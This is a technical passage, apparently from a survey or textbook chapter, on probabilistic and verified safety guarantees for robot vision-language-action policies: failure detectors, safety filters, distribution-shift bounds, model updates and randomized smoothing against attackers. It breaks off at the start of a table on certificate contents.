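A VLA's own signals may show that a run is going wrong, without any forecast of the trajectory. SAFE, a detector by Gu and colleagues (2025), uses a small trained network to compute a risk score from the VLA's internal activity at every step. Conformal prediction then sets an alarm threshold that varies during the run. The threshold is calibrated on successful runs, so if new successful runs are exchangeable with these, at most a share α of them should trigger a false alarm. This calibration does not guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of failures.

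*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. It compares the two detectors under changed conditions, in simulation and on a real arm, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of alarms that precede a failure with the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and a perfect score is 1.

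| Policy | F1, always raising the alarm | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every case. But on the real arm with π0, a detector that raised the alarm in every run had a higher F1 score than either. It catches all failures but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of these runs failed, and F1 doesn't count successful runs without an alarm. The scores are also averages over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so they don't show how many failures a detector catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

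False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean runs. If the mug robot violates its requirement once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 runs will produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. At 20 mugs a day, the household would get roughly one false alarm a day and one correct alarm every 56 days. People there might soon start ignoring the alarms.

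SafeContract needs only the policy's actions. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested it in simulation on three policies with 38 to 262 million parameters. The best warning sign was how often the joints reversed direction. A randomly chosen failed run had a higher reversal rate than a randomly chosen successful one with probability 0.93, 0.79 and 0.91 for the three policies. For the number of speed-limit violations, the probabilities were 0.69, 0.41 and 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gupta calculated the reversal rate over complete runs, so the result doesn't show that a warning would come in time. Gupta also doesn't give false-alarm rates for a chosen threshold.

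The conformal part of SafeContract sets limits on the actions. With a target of 95%, the limits had 97.9% coverage on held-out demonstrations. Coverage measures how often demonstrated actions stay within the limits, not whether a run will succeed. SafeContract also forces the policy's actions to stay within these limits and separate speed limits. Success rates did not improve. They changed from 58% to 57%, from 56.5% to 54.5% and from 62% to 56%, and chance could explain each difference. In many failed runs, the movements were physically acceptable but wrong for the task.

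Even a correct alarm doesn't prevent a violation by itself. In the earlier example, the arm needs 5 cm to stop, so an alarm when it is 14 cm from the person and moving towards them comes too late to keep it 10 cm away. If the mug has slipped from the hand, stopping the arm doesn't help. The robot needs a response that works from its present state, such as stopping, retreating or asking for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction to choose between acting, asking a question and requesting human intervention.

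Each response also changes the rest of the run. If engineers calibrated the detector on uninterrupted runs, its guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the robot stops, backs away and restarts, possibly from a position that no calibration run included.

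## Can a small verified component protect every run of a large policy?

No current tool can analyse a network the size of a large policy, so several recent designs leave the policy unverified and put a small component between it and the motors. Because this component determines every command the motors receive, a proof about it can cover every run in which the proof's assumptions about sensors, motion and people hold, whatever noise the policy draws.

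### Braking along the planned path

A safety filter lets an action through only if the robot will still have a safe response available afterwards. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, describe PACS, a filter for diffusion policies and VLAs that changes the arm's speed but never its path. It works as follows:

1. When the policy outputs an action chunk, the program computes the fastest motion through the chunk's joint positions that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
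2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it considers executing the next short piece of this motion and then braking to a standstill along the same path.
3. It computes the region the arm could occupy during that time, allowing for tracking errors. It also computes the region the person could occupy, given their measured position, the measurement error, the sensor delay and limits on their speed and acceleration.
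4. If the regions cannot overlap while the arm is moving, the arm executes the piece. Otherwise it executes the last braking motion that passed the check.

The arm starts in a safe state, and each new piece of motion comes with a verified way to stop. By induction, the arm always has a verified stop available, so it is never moving when it could touch the person. Sensor delay makes the check more cautious. If people move at up to one metre per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds adds 5 cm to the distance at which the arm brakes.

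Some tasks require contact, so PACS has a second mode that allows it if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. In the experiments, the limit was 0.265 joules for a hand that could move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm per second.

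Römer and colleagues first tested the filter in simulation, on three tasks with a sphere moving across the tabletop. The table lists success rates over 100 runs per task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS controller, braking switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
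| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The paper claims that PACS outperforms control barrier functions "by up to 68 %", which is the difference in percentage points between averages of 72% and 4%. The barrier function had to avoid all contact, so the fairer difference is 65 points. Braking itself barely lowered the average, but converting the policy's hand movements into joint movements lowered it from 91% to 70%. Anyone who uses the filter with a policy that outputs hand movements may see a similar drop.

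A diffusion policy on a real arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier function. The barrier function pushed the arm sideways, often into positions not in the demonstrations, and the policy struggled to recover.

Average success over three tasks (this one, a handover and feeding) was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. Every unfiltered run violated the safety condition, usually for a large part of the run. A violation means that the arm had too much energy at a moment when contact was possible, so it doesn't imply that the arm hit anyone. None of the 120 filtered runs had a violation. If those runs were independent draws from one distribution, they alone would show only that a run satisfies the condition with probability at least 97.5%, at 95% confidence, so the claim about every run depends on the proof.

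### Steering around obstacles

Filters based on control barrier functions can also change the arm's path. At each step, the filter finds the joint velocities closest to the policy's choice that keep the barrier function h from falling faster than a chosen multiple of its current value. If h is the distance to spare and the multiple is 2 per second, an arm with 15 cm to spare may approach at up to 30 cm per second, and one with 5 cm to spare at up to 10 cm per second.

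*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter to existing VLAs without retraining them. A vision-language model picks the obstacle the robot is most likely to hit, and the filter encloses it in an ellipsoid and keeps the gripper outside. The filter doesn't protect the rest of the arm, and it treats the obstacle as stationary. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) extends this kind of filtering to moving obstacles in simulation.

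*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its program builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors and solves Poisson's equation in the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive between obstacles, so it can serve as h. The program enforces the condition at hundreds of points on the arm and enlarges the obstacles enough to protect the arm's surface between those points. When the gripper closes on an object, the program adds points around that object.

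They compared the filters on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu and colleagues created by adding obstacles to standard tasks. Each method controlled 1,600 runs of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

| Method | Task completed | No collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| With VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
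| With VLPSA, held object unprotected | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |

Both filters raised the success rate, partly because they prevented collisions that would have ended the task. VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but left more tasks unfinished, so the two completed about the same share of runs without a collision. In one group of tasks, which varied the object to pick up, VLPSA lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39% but raised the share of runs completed without a collision from 20.8% to 38.2%. The comparison between the two filters somewhat favored VLSA, because the simulator identified the obstacle correctly each time instead of leaving this to the vision-language model.

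Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why VLPSA still had collisions in 8.8% of runs. Some obstacles were never visible to the sensors, and some objects slipped in the gripper after the program had placed points around them. The simulator also sometimes registered contact with invisible geometry, which disturbed the arm enough that it stopped following the commanded velocities. Their guarantee assumes that the map contains every obstacle at its full size or larger, that held objects stay fixed in the hand, and that the motors follow the commands. It also fails if an obstacle moves faster than the sensors and motors can respond.

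### A small network that chooses the action

The small component can choose the action itself instead of correcting a finished one. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a design that splits the policy into two networks. A large model condenses camera images and instructions into a message of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this message and the readings of a few safety sensors, and selects the action.

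In the indoor navigation task, the robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and the small network has roughly 2,000 parameters. The robot's safety sensor is a laser scanner that measures distance along 11 rays. One rule forbids moving forward when the central rays measure less than 20 cm. Verification requires the small network to follow this rule for every possible message from the large model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the large model recognising the obstacle.

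Training doesn't make the small network follow the rules for every input. Before deployment, a program called ε-ProVe identifies regions of the input space where the network does follow them. Outside these certified regions, a run-time check called a shield replaces actions that break a rule.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Steps overridden |
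|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test arena | 99.4% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom large model | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% | 0.74% |

The shield prevented all violations and usually reduced performance only slightly. With the VLA, however, success fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield changed only about one action in 90. A theorem in the paper bounds the loss of reward, but the bound is too weak to be useful here. For the VLA task, which allows 500 steps, it is at least 44 times the highest possible reward.

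The certification is also probabilistic. ε-ProVe tests random samples of 3,500 points, and its result is that, with 99.99% confidence, the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume. The shield is off in this volume, so those errors would reach the motors. Corsi and colleagues bound the share of steps with a violation by

0.005 × (certified share of the inputs) × D

where D is the robot's highest density of visits to any input, relative to visits spread evenly over the input space. If the visits were spread evenly, D would be 1 and the bound for the custom indoor model would be 0.4% of steps. But the small network has 23 inputs in that task. A robot that used only half the range of each would have a D of at least 2²³, or about eight million, and the bound would be useless.

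With three actions and five rules, a program could check every action at every step, which would remove this gap. Corsi and colleagues argue that run-time checks require a lot of computation when actions are continuous and there are many constraints. Verification also shows developers in advance where the shield may have to intervene.

A version of the indoor policy ran on a real wheeled robot without retraining. The robot made 18 runs with the shield and 18 without, and reached its goal in 61% of each. It collided in 28% of the runs without the shield and in none with it. Eighteen runs without a collision support a collision-free probability of at least about 85% per run, at 95% confidence.

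Following the rules prevents collisions only if the sensor readings are right. The 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, so at a distance of 20 cm a table leg up to 6 cm wide can stand between two of them. If a ray returns no valid reading, the program records the maximum distance of 3 metres, the same value as for open space. The program also averages three to five scans, taken about ten times a second. If someone suddenly steps to within 10 cm of the robot, the average may therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to fall below the 20 cm limit. At the simulated robot's top speed, the robot would move 8 to 13 cm in that time.

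### Proving a tube around a stored plan

A third design uses the large model to propose whole routes and verifies the controller that follows them. Before deployment, Nath and colleagues sample plans from a generative planner. For each plan, they bound the states the robot could reach while a small neural controller follows the plan, from any start in a given set and under any disturbance within given limits. If the bounded region avoids all obstacles and ends in the goal, they add the plan to a library. At run time, the planner generates a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

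The robot then reaches the goal without a collision in every run, provided that the equations of motion, the disturbance limits and the map of obstacles are correct. PACS, VLPSA and FEARL do not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. In one test with a simulated wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 runs were safe when the controller directly followed routes planned by a vision-language model, whereas every plan in the library was certified safe for the same set of starts.

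The proofs can also reveal risks that testing would probably miss. A million random simulations of one plan produced only seven collisions, but the computed tube overlapped the obstacle, so the plan would not have entered the library.

The main drawbacks are computing time and a loss of flexibility. For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, verifying one five-second plan took 36 minutes. The proof covered starting positions within 10 cm of the planned one in each direction, but the other nine variables had to start at exactly the planned values. If 1% of the planner's samples are close enough to a new plan, the library needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of containing a good match. At 36 minutes each, verifying them would take about a week.

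If someone moves a stationary obstacle, a program can quickly recheck the stored tubes, which took about an eighth of a second in a two-dimensional example. People who move freely are a bigger problem, because someone walking at one metre per second could be anywhere within five metres of their starting point by the end of a five-second plan. Hardly any tube through a kitchen would then be safe, so the robot would also need a filter such as PACS.

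Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, attempt something harder, a tube that also allows for the policy's errors in generating the plan. They studied a simulated racing drone that had to fly through gates, including combinations of track and gate size that were absent from its training. The radius of their tube is

R = δ₀ + (B × C × ε + w) / (1 − λ)

Here δ₀ is the error in the starting state, and ε is an upper bound on the network's error when it removes noise from a plan. C measures how much the repeated passes amplify that error, B measures how strongly an error in the plan moves the drone, and w measures outside disturbances. λ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each control step. If λ is 0.9, a new error of 3 cm per step can accumulate to 30 cm, which is half the width of the narrowest gate.

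The policy flew through 26 of 30 gates in the untrained combinations, but the rigorous radius was larger than even the widest gate's half-width of one metre. A standard calculation put C between 100,000 and a million. Following the actual sequence of passes reduced it to between 2 and 10, which was still too large. Mitra and colleagues therefore use the tube to diagnose how robust the policy is, and do not claim that it guarantees success. Nath and colleagues avoid the problem because their proof begins with a finished plan and doesn't depend on how well the planner produced it.

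### After the filter intervenes

Filters take the policy into situations it never encountered in training, as the barrier function did in the sorting task. This lowers the success rate without invalidating the safety proof, which holds for any action the policy proposes. But a robot that keeps getting stuck is of little use, and its owner may be tempted to switch the filter off.

Römer and colleagues reply that a robot that brakes along its planned path stays in familiar positions. Their real-world policies receive joint angles and images but no speeds, so their inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly. This may not be true of π0.7, which receives several seconds of camera history, so its developers might have to include pauses in the demonstrations. Wilkinson and colleagues treat each action chunk as a path and steer the arm back to it after a detour, because correcting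 each action separately could let errors build up. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead trains the policy on more diverse demonstrations so that it can continue from the states in which a filter leaves it.

### When stopping is dangerous

PACS relies on the robot being able to reach a state where it can safely remain. An arm bolted to a table can usually do this by stopping, and Römer and colleagues tested the filter only on such arms. A humanoid that stops in mid-step may fall on the person the filter is meant to protect.

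The induction argument works with any verified motion that ends in a lasting safe state, such as finishing the step and standing on both feet, not just with a standstill. However, this makes the filter more conservative. If the humanoid needs a second to reach a stable stance, a person walking at one metre per second covers a metre in that time, so the humanoid has to react at a much greater distance than an arm that stops in 0.2 seconds. The designer must also prove that the robot keeps its balance during the manoeuvre. Corsi and colleagues do not attempt this proof for their four-legged robot and instead assume that a separate walking controller reliably carries out each command.

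Even a fixed arm can cause harm by braking. If it decelerates at 2.5 m/s² while carrying a mug of water, the surface tilts by about 14 degrees, which raises the water by 1 cm at the rim of a mug 8 cm wide. Sloshing can raise it further. A full mug would spill hot water even if the arm kept its distance, so the filter must also limit deceleration, which means the arm must start braking earlier.

### Finishing the task and understanding the rule

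A robot that never moves satisfies "never collide", so enforcing that rule does not ensure that the robot completes its task. If a chair blocks the planned path, PACS stops the arm but cannot find a way around the chair, so the run fails unless the policy proposes another route. Wilkinson and colleagues saw failures when the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter did not allow it to touch, or when getting past an obstacle required a longer plan. Both groups suggest adding a planner in future work. In the mug example, a filter could enforce a distance rule in every run, but tests would still be needed to estimate the probability of reaching the tray on time.

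Many requirements also depend on what the objects are. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the laser scanner in FEARL cannot support a rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table. Even collision avoidance involves some recognition, because a robot has to touch the object it picks up. On their real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the target and the place to put it, and remove both from the obstacle map. If the detector draws its box around a person's hand, the filter no longer protects that hand.

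*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether one learned filter can enforce rules written in ordinary language, including rules it was not trained on. It extends Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the method for finding states from which a violation is still avoidable, to learned representations of images and text. Such a filter could cover many more requirements than a distance sensor. But Wilkinson and colleagues object that the safety of learned filters depends on the accuracy of the models behind them. To enforce "never carry hot drinks over a child", a large network has to recognise the child and the hot drink, and a proof about the rest of the filter applies only when the network recognises both correctly.

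## Does a guarantee survive new conditions, updated models and attackers?

Engineers establish a satisfaction probability for one policy, on one robot, in one range of conditions. The distribution of trajectories changes when the robot moves into a kitchen with different chairs, when the developer releases new weights, or when people who have lived with the robot for a month stop leaning away from it. The old probability carries over only if someone can put an upper bound on how much the distribution has changed.

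### How much a shift can add

Let P be the distribution of trajectories in testing and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of trajectories. The trajectories that violate the specification form one such set, so

Q(violation) ≤ P(violation) + TV(P, Q)

If the violation probability in testing is 0.1% and the distance is 0.02, the violation probability in use can be as high as 2.1%. For a robot that serves 20 mugs a day, that is one violation every two or three days instead of one every 50 days.

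The bound can be exact. When low armchairs went from one scene in 20 to one in five in the earlier example, the distance between the two distributions of scenes was 0.15, and the success rate of the robot that always fails with armchairs fell by exactly 15 percentage points. The rule has to allow for such cases, in which the scenes that become more common are the ones where the robot fails.

Engineers rarely know the total variation distance. Test data contain no information about kinds of scene that occur only in use, and images never repeat exactly, so samples alone can't show how much two distributions of images overlap. Total variation also ignores how much the images differ. Moving a camera by a millimetre can change every image and put the distance between the two distributions close to 1, even if the arm moves almost as before. It therefore helps to compare only the quantities in the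 specification, such as how close the arm comes to the person.

A Wasserstein distance does take size into account. It pairs each test trajectory with one from use, in the way that makes the pairs as similar as possible on average, and reports the average difference W. For the mug, let the difference between two trajectories be the largest gap between their distances to the person, or between their tray positions, at any moment. If a run in use violates the requirement and its partner had a margin of at least m, the two differ by more than m. By Markov's inequality this happens in at most a fraction W/m of pairs, so

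Q(violation) ≤ P(margin below m) + W/m

If all but 0.1% of test runs had a margin of at least 5 cm and W is 1 mm, the bound is again 2.1%.

Several papers bound the gap between a simulator and a real system under assumptions. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares simulated and real motion for N random pairs of states and commands, and takes the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new pair exceeds that difference with probability at most ε. The same formula applies to test runs without failures, so an ε of 0.001 takes 2,995 comparisons at 95% confidence. The result holds only for pairs from the same distribution, so it too can fail after a shift. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) covers the whole state space, but its bound depends on a Lipschitz constant. *SPiDR* (2025)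 uses the disagreement between simulators with different parameters to bound the Wasserstein distance to reality, which works only if the real robot behaves roughly like one of them.

### How far VLAs fall when the scene changes

Developers compare most VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that its test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. High scores therefore measure performance on a very narrow distribution of scenes.

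*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these scenes one at a time and tested ten models. The benchmark has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and each evaluation runs every variant once. The table gives success rates for two of the original models and for the newer world action model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
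| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Camera position or field of view | 15.8% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 96.2% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 58.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 91.2% |

Under the transfer rule, a change in success rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions, so a measured change gives a lower bound on that distance. The camera shift lowered π0's success rate by 78 percentage points, so the distance is at least about 0.78. A small drop doesn't show that the distance is small, because another policy might fail in exactly the scenes that changed.

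Newer models have improved unevenly. A method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% under changed lighting and 82.1% under changed layouts, but 69.7% with a moved camera. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model lost less than two points when the lighting changed but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

Moving the objects far enough can reduce success to zero. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task. OpenVLA and π0 succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks but almost never succeeded once the objects had moved. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks. When the experimenters removed the target object, a model still reached for the object's usual position. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports 0% success on all five tasks it tested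 with swapped object positions, even after further training by reinforcement learning.

A model can seem robust to new wording because it largely ignores the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT did. Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, and its success rate in one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to pick up the original object.

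*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests, with 93,800 runs of seven models. It applies 22 disturbances, including delayed commands and errors in the robot's measurement of its own position, at three strengths. The disturbances lowered the models' success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. The strongest delay, five control steps, left the models with 16–45% of their normal success rates. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced two models' success rates almost to zero, while the other five models kept 60–73% of theirs.

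A model's robustness score depends on the benchmark. π0.5 scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, 62.7% on LIBERO-MOR and 38% in that group of LIBERO-PRO tasks. The scores differ because each benchmark mixes different changes of different strengths, and nobody claims that these mixtures match how often the changes occur in real kitchens. The benchmarks also count only completed tasks, so they don't measure how often the changes cause a robot to get too close to someone.

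A large change in a real robot's surroundings may barely change the images its policy receives. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies, including π0.5, in normal and much dimmer light. The cameras probably adjusted their exposure, since the average brightness of the images fell by only 3% on one camera and 19% on the other. Success changed by −2.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −23 to +19, so the test doesn't rule out a serious loss. Other real-world tests found clearer drops. In *Mask World Model* (2026), which used 20 runs for each combination of task and change, even the most robust policy kept only 62% of its normal success rate when the tablecloth, lighting or object colours changed.

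### Widening the margin in advance

Conformal prediction requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, and they no longer are after a distribution shift. Robust conformal prediction assumes instead that the shift is no larger than a limit r, and chooses a margin that works for every distribution within that limit.

For total variation, the calculation follows from the transfer rule. Suppose an engineer wants 95% coverage, has 99 calibration runs and assumes that r is 0.02. A margin with 97% coverage under the calibration distribution has at least 95% under the shifted one, so the engineer uses the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. If r is at least as large as the permitted error rate, no finite margin can guarantee the coverage. A 99.9% guarantee is therefore impossible under an assumed shift of 0.02, however many calibration runs there are.

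*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of change that allows every score to move slightly and a small share to move arbitrarily far. If scores can rise by any amount in 2% of runs and by up to 0.5 cm in the rest, the margin is the 97th smallest score plus 0.5 cm. This measure suits a slightly moved camera better than total variation alone.

The method works in simulation when the assumed limit is right. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applied it to STL monitors, with a target of 80% coverage under a shifted distribution. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration trajectories each, only the robust version reached the target. It uses a wider margin, so the monitor clears fewer runs.

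Rahaman and colleagues try to keep r small by adapting to conditions the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model to generate synthetic calibration data for the current density, and use the robust margin only for the remaining difference between the generated and real data. For the mug robot, the observed condition might be the number of people in the kitchen. But engineers still have to justify r, and if they collect enough runs in the new conditions to estimate it, they can usually calibrate on those runs directly.

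### When a more cautious robot changes people's behaviour

A robot's own policy can cause the shift. Suppose people keep well back from a fast-moving arm, and engineers calibrate the safety margin on that behaviour. Adding the margin makes the arm slower and more hesitant, so people start reaching past it. The calibration data, collected before the change, no longer describe how people behave around the arm.

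Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. They address it by repeating the calibration, which means deploying the robot with its current margin, recording how others react, computing a new margin and deploying again. They prove that the margin settles if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next. For example, if widening the margin by 1 cm changes the next one by at most 0.5 cm, an error of 8 cm shrinks to at most 4, 2 and then 1 cm. If people react so strongly that the next change is as large or larger, the margin may never settle. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

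A margin that is right only after several rounds leaves people less protected in the meantime. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore add an allowance for people's reaction before each new policy runs. They begin with a margin wide enough to be safe by assumption. After each round, they take the margin that the recorded data support and add

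β × (the largest change in the robot's commands)

where β limits how far people's movements can change per unit of change in the commands. If the data support 40 cm, β is 2 cm per cm/s and the new policy changes the speed by up to 5 cm/s, the new margin is 50 cm. The policy depends on the margin and the margin on the policy, so the program has to find a pair that fits.

This gives a guarantee in every round, but the guarantee depends on β, which nobody has measured for people near a robot arm. A fixed β also assumes that people react gradually. Someone deciding whether to reach across the arm may switch from no to yes after a very small change in the arm's speed. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 600 runs per round for a 95% guarantee and about 1.5 million for a 99.9% guarantee.

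### New weights make a new policy

A software update can change the robot's response to every image. If a developer retrains the mug policy after 2,995 clean runs, those runs are evidence about the old weights. The same applies when a customer adapts a VLA with their own data.

The transfer rule offers one way to reuse the old policy's test results. If the old and new policies' action distributions differ by at most η in total variation at every draw, the distributions of a 20-draw run differ by at most 20η. To keep the added violation probability within 0.1 percentage points, the developer must show that η is at most 0.00005 for every observation the robot might receive. Proving this for a large flow policy would require the same density calculations that make the original problem intractable. In practice, the developer has to repeat the tests, which takes five months at 20 runs a day, or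 use many robots or a validated simulator to finish sooner.

Guarantees that don't depend on the policy's weights are easier to keep when the policy is updated. A proof about a braking filter holds for any action the policy outputs, so it still applies after an update if the filter and the arm stay the same. The probability of reaching the tray on time may change, and only new tests can measure it.

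A supermartingale certificate needs a new check when the policy changes, because the expected value of V after one step depends on the policy's actions. If the policy stays the same and only part of the environment changes, some of the guarantee can survive without a new check. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves between rooms. The certificate shows that, with probability at least 0.88, the robot gets from one room to the next without hitting a wall. Then conditions change in a third room, for example because of a water spill, and nobody knows how the robot will move there.

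VeRecycle counts entering the changed room as a failure. By the gambler's inequality, a robot that starts where V is at most 1 has a probability of at most 1/v of ever reaching a region where V is at least v. If v is the lowest value of V in the changed region and p the original guarantee, the new one is

the smaller of p and 1 − 1/v

In the example, the guarantee falls from 0.88 to 0.70, so v is about 3.3. Lutz and colleagues prove that the old certificate can't support a probability above 0.70 for every possible change in that room. If v is below 1, the old certificate can't support any guarantee.

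In tests on 63 combinations of task and changed room, VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computing time of certifying from scratch, which took 15 minutes on average. It also gave higher guarantees, though a slower program that refined the old certificate often did better still. The method is particularly useful for routes through several rooms, because the robot can switch to a path that the change affects less. In one example, the guarantee for the original route fell to zero, but an alternative through five rooms still had a guaranteed probability of about 0.34, which is low because it is the product of the guarantees for four separate stages.

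The state in these tests has only two dimensions, and someone must know where the change occurred. VeRecycle also can't preserve a certificate after a typical VLA update. New weights may change the robot's motion everywhere, including in the starting states, where V is at most 1. The formula then gives a guarantee of zero or no guarantee at all.

### When someone chooses the scene

Suppose the mug robot fails in only one scene out of 10,000. At 20 mugs a day, it violates its requirement about once every 500 days. An attacker who learns which scene it is and can arrange it can make the robot fail on every attempt. The distance between the ordinary distribution of scenes and the attacker's is 0.9999, so the transfer rule's upper bound on the violation probability is 1.

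Random test runs give little evidence of how a robot will perform against an attacker. A tester needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of encountering the scene at least once, while an attacker can search for it. A claim that covers attackers must hold in every scene they can produce, so it must state what they can change, just as a worst-case claim about the seated person must state how that person may move.

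*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to August 2026. The defences concentrated on checking actions and monitoring the robot at run time. One such defence, a safety filter with its own sensors, can protect people even if someone misleads the policy, provided the filter's own sensor readings and assumptions remain correct.

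### Adding noise to limit an attacker's influence

Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical bound without analysing the network. For an image classifier, a program adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image and outputs the network's most common answer. If that answer has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, altering the image by a Euclidean distance of less than σΦ⁻¹(p) in pixel values can't change the program's answer. The noise makes the original and altered images hard to tell apart, so the network can't respond very differently to them.

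For a policy, the program adds fresh noise to every observation during a run. Suppose the robot satisfies its specification with probability p under this noise, and an attacker's changes to all observations in the run have a combined size of at most B. Then the satisfaction probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The bound holds even if the attacker chooses each change after seeing the run so far. When p is 0.999, the bound is 98.2% if B equals σ, 86.2% if B is 2σ and 53.6% if B is 3σ. Engineers can estimate p from ordinary test runs with the noise switched on, so this method works for a VLA of any size.

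But the changes it covers are tiny. The strongest Gaussian noise in LIBERO-MOR has a σ of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With that σ, if 1% of the 150,528 numbers in a single image change by 0.1, the size of the change is about 3.9, or 78 times σ, and the bound is practically zero. A slightly brighter sweater on the seated person could change the image that much. More noise would raise the bound for a given change, but the policy would then have to work with worse images. The bound also covers only changes to what the robot observes, so it doesn't apply if someone moves the chair, because that changes the required path too.

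Majority voting is also harder for models that generate text or actions, because it needs repeated answers and two acceptable outputs may not be identical. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a classifier that sorts the outputs into groups, such as robot commands or harmful and harmless responses, so that the program can vote on the groups. Their theory allows for a limited error rate in the classifier. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough, with little loss in the certified radius or accuracy.

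For the mug robot, action chunks could be grouped by whether they keep 10 cm from the person, although the classifier would need the person's position. Such a vote protects one decision at a time, and the robot makes 20 in a run. Liu and colleagues list moving from certifying single frames to certifying trajectories among the field's open problems.

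## What would a probabilistic certificate have to state, and would safety standards accept it?

A usable certificate has to state what counts as safe, and in which kitchens, for how long and with which software the guarantee holds. A claim such as "this robot is 99.9% safe" leaves all of this open, so nobody can check it. The table gives possible entries for the mug robot, which now has a braking filter like the one Römer and colleagues tested.

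| Item | Entry for the mug robot | If the certificate omits it |
|---|---|---|
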